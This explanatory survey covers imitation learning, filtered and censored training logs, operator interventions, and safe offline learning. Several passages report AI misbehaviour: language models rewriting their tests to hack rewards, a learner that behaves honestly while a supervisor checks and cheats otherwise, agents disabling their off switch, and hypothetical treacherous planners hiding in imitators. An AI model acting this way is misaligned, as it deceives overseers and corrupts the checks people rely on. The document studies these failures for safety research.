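Vanessa Kosoy sketched a scheme in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the prior weight of malicious models to that of the true model. Christiano agreed that this solves the problem for people who act deterministically, but he thought the ratio might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected it to be small, since a treacherous model has to compute both what the person would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be simpler to specify than one of its own parts. Nobody has measured such a ratio, so the number of questions needed remains unknown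 for realistic models of people.

### Is imitating people safe?

If imitation preserves the demonstrator's record, a good enough imitation of a person should be about as dangerous as a person. Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's death if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a person. But advanced imitation learners will probably imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from imitation must carefully justify every step, and they reject six attempts to do so. They still consider systems dangerous if they plan over the long term to maximize a reward.

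One of the six comes from the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, whose post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) starts from the fact that people plan. A flexible program trained to reproduce human decisions, with a preference for simple explanations, should end up approximating the process behind them, including the planning. But the approximation won't be exact. For example, a person may plan only a limited distance ahead, while the program learns to plan without that limit. The result could be a planner with dangerous goals of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He allowed that the errors might be harmless and that developers might restrict the program to models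 that don't plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned like a machine that takes over the world to make sure it reaches its goal, so the data count against that hypothesis. A model that behaves like a person in most contexts and like a perfect optimizer in a few would also be needlessly complicated. If a small change would make the wrong planner more accurate, training will tend to make that change. Krueger had already answered a similar argument in the comments on his post, that an observer could tell a power-seeking imitation from a real person. He didn't expect developers to achieve indistinguishable imitation in the coming decades, and he worried about the imperfect systems they would build instead.

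The reply works well against a planner that always behaves strangely, but less well against one that does so once in a million episodes, because the training data hardly penalize it and a test of 10,000 episodes will usually miss it. Hubinger and colleagues raise a more specific worry, that a planner inside the model might imitate people during training in order to act differently later. Cohen and Hutter answer that a program that exists only to help predict human actions has no need to believe in a world that persists after its computation ends. They add that training would gradually remove such a planner, because its only useful job during training is to approve the output of the part that imitates people, and a fixed "yes" would do that equally well. They concede that this second argument isn't decisive, since it depends on the model's architecture. The case for safety here therefore rests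 on plausible predictions about what training produces, which go beyond any measurement of closeness.

A different objection applies even if the imitation is good. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew pointed out that no human has controlled humanity because no human was able to, so we have no data on what people would do with vastly greater power. Another participant replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they could dominate the world, and that hardly anyone would want extinction even with total control. Matthew agreed about extinction, but said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. He still expected imitators to be safe, because he doubted they would have such power.

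This objection is strong against the general claim that imitators will be as safe as people have been, but weaker against the narrow claim about extinction. No human log covers situations of overwhelming power, so staying close to the log doesn't determine what an imitator does in them. Even a perfect copy of a person might become a tyrant, because that person might. A contributor to *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the same concern about people in extreme circumstances generally.

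Christiano's objection applies to much simpler machines. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time.

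This follows from the KL divergence of the robot's policy from the person's, KL(robot ‖ person). Always failing gives a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, because the person fails 5% of the time. Stacking slowly, even occasionally, makes the divergence infinite because the person never does it. A robot trained to minimize this divergence would therefore always fail. If the task were giving a patient medication, the closest available imitation could be fatal.

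The theorems on cloning and on asking for help avoid this problem by assuming that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. Cohen and Hutter hope to relax this assumption, and suggest that if the candidate closest to the demonstrator's policy rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too. That may be right, but the robot's closest candidate causes the bad event every time. Christiano suggests falling back on maximization, by having the robot pursue the outcome the person wanted or the approval of someone who rates its actions. He calls this sensible but notes that maximization has its own problems, which were a reason to try imitation.

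## Training on logs from which failures were removed

The results on cloning assumed a complete log, but people who prepare training data often remove the failures. A robotics lab keeps the demonstrations in which the arm picked up the cup, and a language model developer keeps the answers that passed a check. Statisticians use the term selection for keeping or dropping records based on what happened in them. Selection often produces a better policy, because the policy isn't trained to copy the failures, but it also removes the evidence of how often the policy will fail.

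### How filtering changes the log

Let β(a) be the share of action a in the original log, and s(a) the probability that the action succeeds. If a developer deletes every failure, the action's new share is its old share times its success rate, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1:

β′(a) = β(a)·s(a) / m, where m = Σ β(b)·s(b)

Here m is the overall success rate in the original log, which is also the fraction of records that survive.

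Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers at a busy junction wait for a wide gap half the time and squeeze through a narrow one the other half. Waiting succeeds 99% of the time, and squeezing through succeeds 50% of the time. Removing the failures from 1,000 records leaves 495 cautious actions and 250 risky ones. The filtered log contains no failures, but 34% of its actions are risky.

A policy that clones this log exactly will squeeze through 34% of the time, and half of those attempts will fail. Its failure rate is 0.664·0.01 + 0.336·0.50, or 17.4%. The original drivers failed 25.5% of the time, so filtering made the policy safer. But the kept log contains no failures, so anyone who uses it to estimate q, the event's probability under the logged behavior, will get zero. The clone's distance from the kept log is also zero, so every bound on p then implies that the clone never fails. The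 bounds are correct when q is the failure rate of a policy that acts as the kept log does, which is 17.4%.

A developer can repeat the process by running the clone, deleting its failures and training again. Each round multiplies the ratio of risky to cautious actions by 0.50/0.99.

| Rounds of filtering | Share of risky actions | Failures visible in the training log | Policy's real failure rate |
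|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 0 | 17.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 11.0% |
| 3 | 11% | 0 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0 | 1.05% |

The failure rate approaches 1%, which is the cautious action's failure rate, and can't go lower. Reaching that rate requires running all the intermediate policies, and their failures happen in the real world unless the policies run in a simulator.

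Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exactly imitating the successes never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the clone's success rate is Σβ(a)·s(a)²/m, which equals m + Var(s)/m, where Var(s) is the variance of the success rate across the logged actions. The gain can't be negative because a variance can't be. Relative to m, the gain is Var(s)/m², which is also the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old one. In the junction example both are 0.108, and the success rate rises from 74.5% to 82.6%. Russo also proves that this equality between relative gain and divergence holds at every state in problems with many steps, and that filtering finds the best policy within a chi-squared limit that the data determine.

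The same result implies that filtering does nothing when every action is equally likely to fail. If each action fails a quarter of the time, perhaps because the danger comes from other drivers, the variance is zero and the filtered policy is the same as the old one. The developer then has a log with no failures and a clone that fails 25% of the time. Russo counts it as an advantage that this kind of failure is observable, since the policy hardly changes, but only someone who still has the original log can make that comparison.

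Russo's guarantee also covers only the kind of success the developer filtered for. Suppose the company keeps only trips that arrived on time, which happens on 90% of trips with the risky action and 50% with the cautious one. The risky action forces a cyclist to brake 50% of the time and the cautious one 1% of the time, but the cyclist's braking doesn't delay the car. Filtering then raises the share of risky actions from 50% to 64%, and the share of trips on which a cyclist has to brake from 25.5% to 32.5%. Russo warns of a similar problem when developers keep only records whose total reward exceeds a threshold. This can speed up improvement but may pull the policy away from the true objective.

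Filtering changes the mix of situations by the same formula. If half of all attempts at icy junctions fail whatever the driver does, filtering removes about half the records of icy junctions but few of dry ones. The clone then has the fewest examples of the hardest situations, so its copying errors will probably be largest there.

Offline reinforcement learning makes the junction more dangerous than cloning does. Neither action ever fails in the kept log, so if the reward favors the risky action at all, for example by rewarding speed, the learner will take it every time. It will then fail 50% of the time, about twice the original drivers' rate. Pessimism hardly helps, because the risky action still has 250 entries. A penalty proportional to 1/√n is only 1.4 times as large for the risky action as for the cautious one.

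### Deleted failures and records cut short

Some logs contain the beginning of each failure but not the end. A simulator may stop recording when a robot falls over, or an operator may halt a run that is going badly. Statisticians call a record censored when it ends before its outcome appears. Unlike deletion, censoring leaves evidence in the log, because the record is shorter than it should be.

At the junction, such a log would hold all 1,000 decisions, but 255 of them would have no recorded next step. A clone learns only which action the drivers chose, so it would squeeze through half the time, as they did. Half of the risky decisions would have no next step, so a pessimistic learner that assumes the worst about missing steps would avoid them.

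| Treatment of the 255 failures | Clone's failure rate | Failure rate of a pessimistic learner rewarded for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 17.4% | 50% |
| Cut short at the failure | 25.5% | 1% |

The better way to treat failures in the logs depends on the learner. Deleting them helps a learner that imitates the logged behavior but misleads one that optimizes reward. Cutting them short doesn't help the imitator, but it can be enough for a learner that is sufficiently pessimistic about the missing steps.

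The learner also has to distinguish failures from other endings. If the recording stops when a car reaches its destination, the shortest records may be the best ones, and a learner that avoids short records will take longer than necessary to arrive. Someone therefore has to mark successful endings, for example by treating the goal as a place where the car could stay forever.

### The survival instinct

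Li and colleagues developed this idea into a theorem in 2023. They call the tendency of pessimistic learners to stay within the support a "survival instinct." Their theorem concerns a learner whose log may contain the wrong rewards. If the learner is pessimistic enough, it approximately maximizes the logged reward subject to staying within the support, even though it was never given that constraint.

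The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as possible on the logged reward and on any other reward that matches it within the log's support. One such reward subtracts a large penalty for every step outside the support, and a policy can do well on that reward only if it rarely leaves the support.

The safety part of the theorem can be written as

(1−γ) · Σ γᵗ · Pr(the policy has left the support by step t) ≤ O(ι)

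where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps, and O(ι) means at most a constant times ι. The quantity ι shrinks as the log grows and the learner becomes more pessimistic. For an event that must stay below one in a million, ι has to be about that small. Late failures also count for very little. With γ at 0.99, a policy that always leaves the support at step 1,000 contributes only 0.00004 to the sum.

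Turning this into a claim about safety requires several conditions:

- The log covers everything that the best policy would do.
- The log contains only safe states.
- At least one safe policy stays within the support.
- What follows each logged action follows the world's real odds.

The last condition is easy to overlook because it is part of how Li and colleagues define a log. They note that a developer can meet the condition on safe states by filtering out the unsafe ones afterward. Whether this works depends on which entries the developer removes. Suppose a log has one entry in which a car tries to squeeze through a gap and hits a truck, and another that starts from the wreck. If the developer removes only the second entry, wrecks fall outside the support, and the learner will avoid actions that lead to them. Removing the first entry as well changes the apparent odds of getting through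 the gap, so the theorem no longer applies.

Removing failures from a log causes problems when an action fails only some of the time, because its successes stay in the log. This doesn't happen in a deterministic environment. If an action in a given state always causes a collision, deleting the collisions also deletes every example of that action in that state, and a pessimistic learner avoids actions that are missing from the log.

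Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small grid world, in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. They stopped a recording when the agent touched lava and otherwise let it run to the end of the episode. An agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. They then trained a pessimistic learner on three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random, and the true reward with its sign reversed. All three produced the same policy, which reached the key. The learner gave the lowest value to recordings shorter than a full episode, so it avoided the lava even when the reward favored touching it. A clone of the same log failed because it copied actions that appear in the log but lead, a few steps later, to places where the log stops.

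To test whether this happens outside a toy example, they trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on simulated walking robots and 15 robot-arm tasks. The clearest success was with Hopper, a one-legged robot whose task is to move forward without falling. Each recording ends when the robot falls, so in most of its logs, longer recordings also have better scores. Two provably pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally learned to hop well from the wrong rewards and kept the robot upright for longer. In a few cases, they did better than with the true reward.

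The negative results fit the explanation just as well. Recordings of HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, last exactly 1,000 steps however badly it runs, so their length doesn't show how well it did. Algorithms trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better there than a clone. Logs that mixed the behavior of many policies also gave worse results, because they contained many ways to survive and only some were good. One popular algorithm, CQL, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a two-legged robot whose recordings do end at falls, which suggests that it isn't pessimistic enough for the theorem to apply. Training on wrong rewards can therefore also show how much of a policy's good behavior comes from the makeup of its log rather than from the rewards.

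The most direct experiment on safety used a benchmark that assigns a cost to dangerous behavior by simulated robots. Li and colleagues deleted every step with a non-zero cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The resulting policies were roughly as good as those of the best specialized method for each task, even though the specialized methods used the whole log and were given the cost limit. Costs stayed low except on tasks in which the robot moves in a circle. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they don't establish that deletion is harmless when chance determines whether an action ends badly.

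### Keeping the failures for a different purpose

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, later measured how much worse a robot performs when failures are deleted from its training data. They recorded 200,000 steps of a wheeled robot finding its way through a cluttered simulated room, with nine steps from successful runs for every one from a run that ended in a collision. They trained policies in four ways and tested each in three simulated rooms.

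| Training | Use of the failures | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Deleted | 13.1% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Deleted | 12.3% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Mixed in with the successes | 14.8% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Used only to estimate how good a state or action is | 10.9% |

Training the policy on successes and failures together gave worse results than deleting the failures. The algorithm improves its policy by imitating logged actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated value. Actions that led to collisions got less weight, but apparently still enough to do harm. The most successful arrangement used collisions to lower the estimated value of dangerous places, but had the policy imitate only successful runs. The policy could then prefer the safer of the successful actions, which are hard to identify from a log without failures.

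The gains are modest. Collision rates varied between trials by 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, about as much as the methods differed, and most of the improvement came from the most crowded room, where the new method collided on 25.3% of trips and the clone on 30.7%. In trials on two real robots, the new method avoided collisions on courses where the others hit something or got stuck, but the researchers report only trajectories and videos, not rates. The results support keeping failures in the logs, as long as the policy doesn't imitate them. Even with both steps, the policy still crashes on one trip in nine, which isn't safe by any normal standard.

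### A certificate for the training set

If developers are going to filter a log, they might at least want to know how clean the result is. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, offer a statistical guarantee on this. They call a recorded run unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget, where the cost counts things such as speeding or entering a hazardous area. Their method doesn't need the cost of each step:

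1. A neural network learns to score how safe a state is from pairs of short clips, each labeled only with which clip is safer. Each run gets the average score of its states.
2. Someone checks 200 randomly chosen runs and notes whether each exceeded the budget.
3. The method starts with the 15% of runs that score highest. It lowers the threshold for as long as a statistical test on the checked runs rules out that more than 25% of the selection is unsafe.
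4. It clones a policy from the selected runs.

The method has at most a 10% chance, over the random choice of the 200 runs, of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of runs are unsafe. If even the strictest threshold fails the test, the method selects a conservative number of runs and labels the selection uncertified.

A certificate is less trustworthy on tasks where the method rarely issues one. The 10% covers the chance that the method issues a certificate and that certificate is wrong, which can be small because the method almost never issues one. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, fewer than 1% of simulated draws produced a certificate, and every certificate was wrong.

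Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 simulated tasks. Cloning the whole log kept the average cost within the budget on only 2 tasks, while the new method did so on 12. Only 4 of the 15 selections received a certificate, so the 12 include tasks without one. Choosing runs by their reward, a common filter, produced unsafe policies on all 15 tasks.

The certificate applies only to the training set, not to the policy trained on it. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, below the 25% limit, although the method had not certified this selection. The policy cloned from these runs still had an average cost of 58.9, against a budget of 20. Costs varied widely across the five training runs, with a 95% interval of about ±62 around the average. A clone trained on a larger selection made with the same scores had a cost of 14.6, so the smaller selection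 may have contained too little data.

A policy cloned from a log without violations can still exceed the budget. Haroon and Fleming used correct labels to clone only runs that were within the budget. Over 20 tasks, including five from another benchmark, these clones exceeded the budget on average on 3. The violations look worse when counted by episode. Pooling the 15 main tasks, the researchers put the probability of exceeding the budget in an episode at 24.3% for these clones, compared with 22.4% for clones of the runs the method selected and 62.7% for clones of all runs.

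Haroon and Fleming attribute the failures to two causes. The first is that a run with a cost of 24.9 counts as safe under a budget of 25, so a clone that copies many such runs with slight errors will often go over. The second is errors in cloning, which they consider the main cause on Swimmer. Selection by luck may also contribute. If a way of driving stays within the budget half the time, half of its runs end up in the clean log, just as the lucky risky actions did at the junction.

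Haroon and Fleming also tried deleting short segments instead of whole runs, but even with correct labels this gave safe policies on only 2 of the 15 tasks. They argue that avoiding danger takes many coordinated steps, which a filter on small pieces breaks up. The choice of learner also mattered. They retrained CDT, which aims for high reward within a safety limit, on the certified selections from four tasks, and all 36 runs stayed within the budget. When they allowed up to 40% unsafe runs in a selection, clones stayed within the budget on 22 of 24 selections, but CDT went over on at least one selection from every navigation task. A clone averages over its log, so a minority of bad runs has limited influence, whereas a learner that seeks reward favors the bad runs if they have high reward.

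All of these experiments ran in simulators and used the simulators' own cost functions to make the safety comparisons. People comparing clips would make mistakes, which the experiments only approximated by adding noise.

### Filtering what language models learn

Language model developers use the same kind of filter, often to remove reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task, such as by rewriting the tests that check its code. If a program can identify every hack, deleting the hacks before training should prevent the model from learning them. Three experiments have tried this, and their results conflict.

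In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case, which counted as a hack. The researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and the model hacked in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones that weren't hacks, and checked the selection by hand. Then they removed the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on these hack-free answers.

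After training without the instruction, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same type. Training on the same answers with the instruction left in the prompts reduced hacking. The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer probably explains the difference. Every answer in the training data was honest, but 32% of the reasoning passages stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. Without the instruction, nothing in the prompt explained this focus on the tests, so training taught the model to focus on them by default.

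Training on the same answers also increased hacking in GPT-4o, a larger model than the one that wrote them. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, but by less than training with the instruction left in did. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers didn't test training on the answers without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning causes the effect.

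Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, filtered during reinforcement learning instead of before it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. A deliberate flaw let the model replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Without countermeasures, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking.

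The researchers then screened out hacks with perfect accuracy. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and the program dropped the hacks before they could affect the model through the reward. Hacking still took over in four of ten runs. In an earlier version of the experiment, with three runs half as long, hacking had risen to only 0.9% under the same screening, so a short test could easily have missed the problem.

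The definition of a hack explains this result. An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. Screening therefore left in the training data answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, which earned the full reward, and answers that replaced the tests so clumsily that the model's solution failed even those. In an example run that Wong and colleagues show, these two kinds made up most of the answers left after screening. The model kept learning to replace the tests, and once it did so routinely, it hacked whenever its solution passed its own tests without solving the problem.

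Wong and colleagues point out that screening also never teaches the model that hacking is bad. A penalty does, because it leaves the hack in the data with a low score. Keeping collisions in the data gave Wang and colleagues' robot the same advantage. When Wong and colleagues use screening elsewhere, they pair it with an oversensitive monitor, so it removes many of the attempts along with the hacks.

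*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which filtering did work. A model plays an arithmetic game in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or making the test always report success. A separate check, hidden from the model, shows whether it really solved the puzzle.

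The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The filter could not remove them because a hack passes the test by definition. Hacks therefore have a success rate of 1 in the filtering formula, so filtering can only increase their share.

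They fine-tuned several models on these solutions and then trained them with reinforcement learning, using the flawed test as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, ended up hacking in over 96% of its answers. When they removed the 1.2% before fine-tuning and changed nothing else, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout. It also solved about 78% of the puzzles without hacking, more than under any other countermeasure they tried.

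To check that the share of hacks was responsible, Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions containing 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. Hacking started earlier when the data contained more hacks. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate leveled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly 45% to 52% with the other two. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three sets, but at different speeds.

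| | 2025 experiment | Wong and colleagues | Khalifa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the training answers | GPT-4o-mini, told to pass the tests even by special-casing | The model in training, at every step | o4-mini, with no such instruction |
| When filtering happened | Before fine-tuning | During reinforcement learning | Before fine-tuning |
| What the filter left | Honest answers, many with reasoning about passing the tests | Attempts at hacking, and correct answers that also replaced the tests | Solutions that really solved the puzzle |
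| Hacking after training | Higher than before | Took over in 4 of 10 runs | Near zero |

The filtering formula may explain why the results differ if we treat a habit, such as worrying about the tests or replacing them, as the action and an honest outcome as success. Removing the hacks also removes a habit that nearly always leads to one, but a habit that often ends honestly survives, like the risky drivers who got through. In the 2025 experiment, the model often thought about passing the tests and then wrote an honest program. Wong and colleagues' model could replace the tests and still solve the problem. In the arithmetic game, o4-mini seems to have cheated mainly when it was stuck, so cheating and honest solutions would rarely have appeared together.

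The models also differed in whether they needed logged examples to learn hacking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned it only after seeing examples, so removing them removed the source of the behavior. Qwen3-4B found the flaw in the programming environment by itself in every run without a countermeasure, so new attempts kept appearing. Even in the arithmetic game, two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues first tested learned to hack from the reward alone. Removing hacks from a log can't prevent such models from discovering them later.

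Both explanations may be true. The experiments used different models, tasks and kinds of training, and nobody has varied these one at a time. In the meantime, a developer can count how often the suspect habit appears in the data left after filtering. In the 2025 experiment, searching the "perfect" examples before training would have found reasoning about passing the tests in about a third of them.

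## Logs shaped by operators who stepped in

When a human operator watches a machine and steps in at bad moments, most failures never happen, so even a complete and accurate log contains few of them. A developer could in principle restore failures that were deleted from a log, but not failures that the operator prevented. Such logs are common because supervision is the responsible way to run a system that nobody trusts yet. In a takeover, the operator replaces the action that the policy proposed.

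Suppose a delivery cart proposes to go or wait at each road crossing while a remote operator watches. In this invented example, the cart proposes to go at 3,000 of 10,000 crossings (30%). Going would cause a collision in 600 of those cases (20%), and the operator prevents 570 of the collisions (95%). The log therefore contains 30 collisions, a rate of 0.3% over all crossings.

A policy that copies the cart's proposals exactly but runs without the operator collides at 6% of crossings, 20 times the logged rate, even though its divergence from the logged proposals is zero. As with filtered logs, the bounds on p hold only if q is correct. A developer who estimates q from this log will get 0.3%, but that is the failure rate of the cart and the operator together, and the policy copies only the cart. Even a log of ten million crossings wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would only estimate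 the same 0.3% more precisely.

### Ways to record a takeover

What a clone learns depends on how the company stores the 570 takeovers. If the operator sees dangers that the log's descriptions of the crossings leave out, a clone can learn how often to go but not when.

The log may pair the cart's proposal with the outcome after the operator's rescue. In that case, it contains 3,000 decisions to go, only 30 of which ended badly. The clone goes at 30% of crossings and collides at 6%.

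If the log stores the executed action without flagging who chose it, it records 570 decisions to go as decisions to wait. The clone goes at 24.3% of crossings and collides at about 4.9%. It has learned a little of the operator's caution, but applies it evenly across all crossings instead of concentrating it on the dangerous ones as the operator did.

The recorder may also stop just before the disputed decision, or someone may delete the whole episode. That leaves 9,430 decisions, of which 2,430 were to go. The clone goes at 25.8% of crossings and collides at about 5.2%.

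Offline reinforcement learning does worse with all three logs. Suppose crossing without waiting earns 1 point and a collision loses 50. Going every time leads to a collision at 20% of crossings, so it loses 9 points on average. But if only 1% of logged decisions to go ended in a collision, going seems to gain half a point, and the learner goes every time. As at the busy junction, penalties for rare actions have little effect.

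| What the log stores | Apparent collision rate when going | Clone's collision rate | Collision rate of a learner rewarded for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, rescued outcome | 1.0% | 6.0% | 20% |
| Executed action, no flag | 1.2% | 4.9% | 20% |
| Nothing from the disputed decision onward | 1.2% | 5.2% | 20% |
| Proposed action, then a visible break | 20%, if breaks count as collisions | 6.0% | 0% |
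| Both actions, a flag and the outcome | 20%, if takeovers count as collisions | 6.0% or 4.9%, depending on which action it copies | 0% |

A better operator makes the log look safer but barely changes the clone. Even if the operator prevented every collision and the log contained none, a clone of the executed actions would still collide at 4.8% of crossings.

### What a visible break or a flag makes possible

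A pessimistic learner can recover much of the missing information if it can see where a record breaks off, as with records cut short by failures. Of the 3,000 proposals to go, 570 have no recorded ending and 30 end in a collision. The learner counts all 600 as collisions, which gives the true collision rate of 20%, so it chooses to wait.

The match is exact only because this operator never stops a harmless crossing. If the operator had also stopped 300 harmless ones, the learner's risk estimate would be 30%, which errs on the safe side. The record must also end with the proposal to cross. If the recorder drops the proposal, the break comes right after the cart's approach to the crossing, and the learner can't link the break to the decision to cross. A clone gains nothing from the break, whether or not the proposal is recorded.

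If the log stores the proposed action, the executed action and a flag for each takeover, a developer can wait until training to decide how to use the takeovers. The developer can treat each one as a failure of the proposal, use the operator's action as a correction, or count takeovers as a first step toward estimating the cart's collision rate without the operator. The flag alone doesn't make cloning safe, because a developer who still clones the executed actions gets the same 4.9%.

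Researchers have studied the same choice for safety filters, programs that automatically replace a policy's unsafe actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, calls it "naive" to store the proposed action with the result of the corrected one. The alternatives are to add a penalty to that entry, store the safe action instead, or learn from both versions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends estimating values from the executed action, since otherwise the program assigns outcomes to actions that were never executed. The method in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both actions. It estimates values from the executed one and penalizes proposals that the filter would have to correct, so the filter intervenes less as training goes on.

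### Which algorithms ignore an override

When a program learns while someone is overriding it, the result depends on the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out how. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In that model the world always carries out the action that the policy picks. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one more function,

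P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the policy is π. If a state records whether a crossing is dangerous, the cart's operator looks like this:

P_A(go | π, dangerous) = 0.05 · π(go | dangerous)

P_A(go | π, clear) = π(go | clear)

The function depends on the whole policy, so it can also describe an overseer who checks how the policy behaves in other situations before letting it act.

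Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the executed action toward

R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The Q-learning target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The operator doesn't appear in the formula. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the same values as it would without overrides, provided every action actually happens in every state infinitely often.

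Q-learning therefore learns the cart's danger from the 5% of cases that the operator misses, and the learned policy waits at dangerous crossings whether or not anyone is watching. If the operator never missed, the log would contain no such cases and the theorem's condition would fail. The data must also show which crossings are dangerous. Otherwise, Q-learning averages over all the times the cart actually went and arrives at the misleading 1.2%.

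Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of a particular next action instead of the best one. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the policy and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was actually taken, so it accounts for future overrides but not for one at the current step. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they adapt fully to overrides.

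An experiment by Langlois and Everitt shows the danger of adapting. A program chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating earns one point more in either. Before the program does the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program loses 3 points. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended the same way.

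| Algorithm | Task it chooses | What it does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats in both places, and the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats where nobody checks | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Behaves honestly in the simulation and cheats in reality | 3 |

The algorithm with the highest reward had learned to deceive its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms with the lowest reward may be preferable, because their open cheating exposes the flaw in the reward.

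Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another test, a program can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, but many of its later actions then become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they ignore anything that changes their actions, including damage they do to themselves. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it, but both disabled their off switch in a third test.

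Recording the action from before the override can reverse these results. Q-learning then treats the override as part of the environment, which would keep the agent off the whisky. In the cart example, the same change would hide most of the danger, because going at a dangerous crossing would appear to end in a collision only 5% of the time. These proofs also assume unlimited trials and a separate table entry for each state and action, so they don't guarantee anything for a neural network trained on a fixed log.

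### Training under interventions for use without them

Another option is to keep the operator. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy trained behind a safety filter may depend on it and perform badly without it, but adds that this doesn't matter if the filter stays. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deliberately uses the same filter in training and in use, so that its robots learn to work within the filter's limits and avoid needless overrides. By the same reasoning, 0.3% is a fair estimate for a clone of the cart's proposals that runs under the same operator with the same workload.

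Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, deal with the harder case, in which the protection will go away. Their algorithm, SAILR, needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting position and an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to failure. It repeats three steps:

1. The learner proposes an action. If the action is riskier than the backup policy's choice by more than a threshold η, the backup takes over and steers to safety.
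2. The program records the learner's proposal and treats the episode as having ended there, with a reward of −1. Ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1, and a real failure earns 0, so needing a rescue costs more than failing.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains on these altered records.

The learner never finds out that the rescue worked. It therefore learns to avoid situations that trigger one, and if it almost never triggers a rescue, removing the backup changes almost nothing. The theorem limits the probability that the policy fails when it runs alone, with later failures discounted, to at most

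Q̄ + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

Here Q̄ is the backup policy's estimated failure probability from the start, σ allows for errors in the risk estimates, γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far the learner falls short of the best possible score on the altered task. Because the threshold is divided by 1 − γ, a threshold of 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the bound when γ is 0.99. At that γ, guaranteeing a failure rate near one in a million would take a threshold of about one in a hundred million, and risk estimates accurate to about the same level.

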